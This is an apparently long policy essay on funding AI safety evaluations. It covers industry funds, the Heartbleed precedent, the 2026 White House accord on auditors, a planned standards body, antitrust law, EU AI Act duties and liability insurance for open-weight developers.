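Governments don't have to write every test themselves. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, set out four options: a government agency can write a test, work on it with contractors, give grants to outside groups, or leave the job to AI companies. They propose nine criteria for deciding first who is capable of writing a particular test and then who is suitable. An AI company may have the best technical knowledge but has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own model. A government would probably have to write a test that draws on classified information about nuclear weapons, while university researchers with a grant could write a test for bias.

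Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend accreditation for evaluators, free public tools, and brokers who would introduce outside evaluators to AI companies. These measures would cost much less than running a large institute, but somebody would still have to pay the evaluators.

### Industry funds and the lesson of Heartbleed

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is the main pool of industry money for outside safety research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Some of that came from philanthropists: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The fund is still active and was one of FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025.

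The initial sum is less than 3% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The companies chose how much to give, and each knew that its rivals could use any published results. Pooling contributions helps researchers stay independent, because a researcher who criticises one contributor still has other funders. It helps less when researchers criticise the whole industry.

A compulsory levy would raise more, but its design would determine who paid. A charge on revenue would fall mostly on closed developers, since a company that gives its model away may have little revenue to tax. Governments could also charge the cloud companies that host open-weight models for paying customers. That would cover commercial use of foreign models such as Qwen, but people who run the models on their own machines would still pay nothing.

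Open-source software provides a precedent for voluntary funding. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted traffic for much of the web. The flaw let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Some of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL, but it had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer.

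Within weeks, the non-profit Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total. The initiative's early grants paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. It also looked for other neglected projects and created a badge for projects that follow good security practices.

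The arrangement lasted longer than the original pledges. In 2020 the Open Source Security Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation, took over the initiative's work, and still runs the badge programme. In 2021 its members promised $10 million a year. That December, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, another widely used program that volunteers maintained. The following May, industry leaders drew up a two-year security plan that would cost about $150 million, and companies initially pledged about $30 million towards it.

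Voluntary funding can last, but in this case the largest pledges came after public failures and fell well short of the estimated need. The companies also had a strong private reason to contribute, because Heartbleed exposed their own servers. An AI developer has a similar reason to fund a content filter it uses itself, but less reason to pay for protecting strangers from a model somebody else released.

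### Auditors and a standards body

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Each promised to set up internal safety controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and create a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", and its text allows for the steps to become law later, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

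The companies have since agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each is due to hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

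Each company pays for its own audit, so the accord creates no common fund. It may still make free riding harder among the six signatories, because a company that did nothing by the end of the year would stand out. All of them except Anthropic have released open-weight models. But Amazon, which released the open-weight model Ergo in December, did not sign, and neither did Microsoft or any Chinese developer.

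The accord also has no rules about who counts as a competent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut. A thorough audit takes more staff and may produce unwelcome findings, so a company that can choose its auditor has reason to prefer a superficial one. Both writers work for the kind of firm that would gain business from stricter requirements, but the problem is familiar wherever the client picks and pays the inspector.

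In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step towards self-regulation, although it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Self-regulation can adapt more quickly than legislation, and it also lets the companies decide how much independence to accept.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could certify auditors. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would also set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, according to Stan's *Google,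 OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

The plan is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and is funded largely by their fees and fines. That arrangement works because the law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without a legal duty to join, a developer that disliked the fees or the standards could stay out. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised Trump against the idea.

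The planned body would leave the companies being audited in charge of certifying their auditors. It could also disadvantage open-weight developers, since all three founders keep their best models closed. Esposito and Zhang show in their model that firms gain by steering tests towards their own strengths, and that they gain more when the scores matter more for regulation and reputation. For example, a closed service could easily meet a standard that required developers to monitor every user, but an open-weight release could not meet it at all.

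### Competition law

Companies that want to share the cost of safety research also have to consider competition law. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

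Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks most joint safety work would survive a legal challenge. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and such an exercise is unlikely to raise serious concerns. Other ways of sharing the burden are riskier:

- If two developers agreed not to undercut each other so that both could afford safety research, a court could treat this as illegal price fixing.
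- If one agreed to serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work, they would be dividing the market.
- If several agreed to stop developing a model whenever a test found a dangerous ability, a court might see an illegal agreement to restrict output.

A shared auditor does not necessarily remove the legal risk. If every developer hired the same auditor and promised to pause whenever any one of them failed a test, one company's failure would hold back its rivals' products. The developers could argue in court that the tests were objective and the auditor independent, but they might still lose. A pause would be legally safe if the law required it or if each company decided on it independently.

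The uncertainty matters because competition cases are expensive. Both the government and private businesses can sue, and a business that wins can normally recover three times its losses. Anthropic asked for official guidance on safety cooperation in 2024. Still, nobody has measured how much research the law deters, and the Forum's members already exchange sensitive information. Companies that would rather not cooperate may also use the fear of lawsuits as an excuse.

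Felstead surveys four possible remedies:

| Remedy | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Most joint research can already get the rule of reason, and damages limited to actual losses, under this 1993 law; an amendment could add temporary safety pauses | Congress would have to act |
| Exempt safety information from competition law | Companies could exchange information to prevent or reduce serious risks from frontier models, as they can for cybersecurity threats | Congress would have to act |
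| Issue new official guidelines | Regulators could promise not to challenge certain safety projects | Private plaintiffs could still sue |
| Ask for a business review letter | The Justice Department would state whether it intends to challenge a particular plan | It may decline to answer, or change its mind later |

Regulators had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" for projects that were very unlikely to reduce competition. A project could qualify if the partners together had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three other independent research efforts could take its place. The largest AI companies would probably have exceeded the 20% limit, so they would need a zone written for safety research.

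All four remedies would cost taxpayers little, but they only permit cooperation and don't require it. A developer that expects to use its rivals' research for free would still have the same reason to wait. The partners could also keep their results to themselves, which would leave most open-weight developers no better off. Congress could reduce that problem by making publication a condition of legal protection, with an exception for findings that would help attackers.

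### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act makes developers pay for some safety work directly. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, apply to any developer that makes one available in the EU, even for free or from abroad. The ordinary duties include preparing technical documents for regulators and information for companies that build on the model.

Open-source developers are exempt from those two duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They still need a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence is not open source if it requires some commercial users to obtain separate permission. Kimi K3's licence probably does not qualify, because it requires large hosting businesses to sign an agreement.

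The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. Under the Act, a model falls into this group by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, although the developer can dispute this. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it plans to give the weights away. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

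Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Someone who removes a model's refusals for a few dollars uses far less than that. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, a European company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the developer's duties instead. The cost then moves from a large foreign developer to a local business that may know much less about the model.

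The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, offers a useful way to share testing costs. Signatories must normally bring in independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, but they can skip this step if their model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the Code's process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests of dangerous abilities, apart from negligible error, and have no known differences that would increase the risk. The developer must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison.

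A developer can most easily meet the last condition with its own earlier models. But a rival's model could also serve if its weights and test results were public, so one thorough assessment of an open-weight model might spare several other developers the cost of outside testing. This is free riding, but it would mostly avoid repeated work. Because the new model cannot score higher than the old one, the rule also guards against the gradual increase in danger that worries critics of marginal risk. However, a model could qualify as a reference because of its age, even if nobody had assessed it to the Code's standard.

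Most leading American developers signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused, and the Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

### How developers might respond

A rule that requires more testing for open releases can lead a developer to keep its weights closed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before testing costs a company would earn $15 million from an open release, through hosting and related services, and $12 million from a closed one. If the law required $5 million of testing for the open release and $1 million for the closed one, the company would be left with $10 million from the open release and $11 million from the closed one. It would then choose the closed release, and the public would get neither the weights nor the extra $4 million of testing.

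Exempting open models from testing can have the opposite effect. A second company would earn $15 million from an open release and $18 million from a closed one. If closed models needed $5 million of testing and open ones none, its profit from a closed release would fall to $13 million, so it would publish the weights without testing the model. If the model were dangerous, this would be the worst result, because nobody could withdraw the weights later.

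The European rules avoid most of this problem because their exemption saves open developers only some paperwork and does not cover the most powerful models. The rules could still encourage a developer to keep its training compute just below the threshold, particularly if its model would gain little from more.

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from certain lawsuits if it meets set conditions. It rewards developers for safety work instead of fining those that neglect it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, should certify AI developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misused their models.

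The developer would pay for certification, but some of the cost would fall on victims who could no longer sue. Whether the public gained would depend on the conditions for certification. A certificate for an open-weight model would mean little unless the certifier had tested what the model could do after harmful retraining. Certifiers might also compete for customers by being lenient, so government oversight matters.

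The reward is worth most to a rich company that expects to face lawsuits. A small laboratory with little money has little to lose in court, and a foreign one may be out of the court's reach, so neither has much reason to pay for a certificate.

### Insurance and developers that cannot pay

Liability makes a developer consider harm to others only up to the amount it can pay. Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, which is an expected harm of $100 million. If the developer has only $50 million, its expected loss is at most $500,000. A precaution that costs $3 million and halves the risk would save society $50 million on average but the developer only $250,000, so the developer would not take it.

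Compulsory insurance could restore part of the incentive. If the developer had to buy $1 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it. Spending $3 million on the precaution would then save $5 million on insurance. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer took the precaution. Otherwise insurance can make the developer less careful, because the insurer bears the risk.

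Insurers have several ways to prevent this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how they can inspect a company, charge more for riskier behaviour, make the company pay part of any loss, or refuse to cover it. Some have also funded safety research. An insurer that covered every major developer could profit from funding a safety project too expensive for any one of them, because it would save on claims from all of them.

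That saving is much harder to capture if each developer has a different insurer. This is partly why Trout favours a single specialised insurer for the major developers, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would limit the compulsory cover to catastrophes and ban "pure captives", insurers that belong to the one company they cover and so leave the risk with it. A mutual would spread the risk, but the firms it inspects would also own it, and they might prefer lenient inspections.

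In other industries, insurers have enforced safety rules and spread good practices, but they have also underpriced policies to win customers and encouraged clients to meet requirements only on paper or hide information. AI insurance would be especially difficult to price because insurers have almost no past catastrophes from which to estimate the risk.

A duty to insure is harder to apply to models released for free. A university laboratory or a start-up that earns nothing from its model could not afford a $10 million premium. Without an exemption for poor developers, only rich companies could release powerful open-weight models, but an exemption would leave out the developers least able to compensate victims. Limiting the duty to the most capable models would help, but companies abroad could also release such models without buying the insurance. Their rivals would then pay premiums that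 those companies avoided.

An insurer's usual tools also work poorly once the weights are public. The insurer can require tests before release, including tests of whether the model can be retrained to cause harm, but afterwards it cannot inspect everyone who runs the model or make them install an update. Cancelling the policy would not disable existing copies. A claim might arrive years later over a version that strangers had altered, and the victim would have to prove which model caused the damage.

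The insurer could charge one large premium at release to cover all these later claims, which would make a free release even harder to afford. If it charged annual premiums instead, the developer might go out of business and stop paying while people were still using its model. Victims of a later attack would then have no developer to sue and perhaps no insurance to claim on, so they would bear the loss themselves or ask taxpayers for help.
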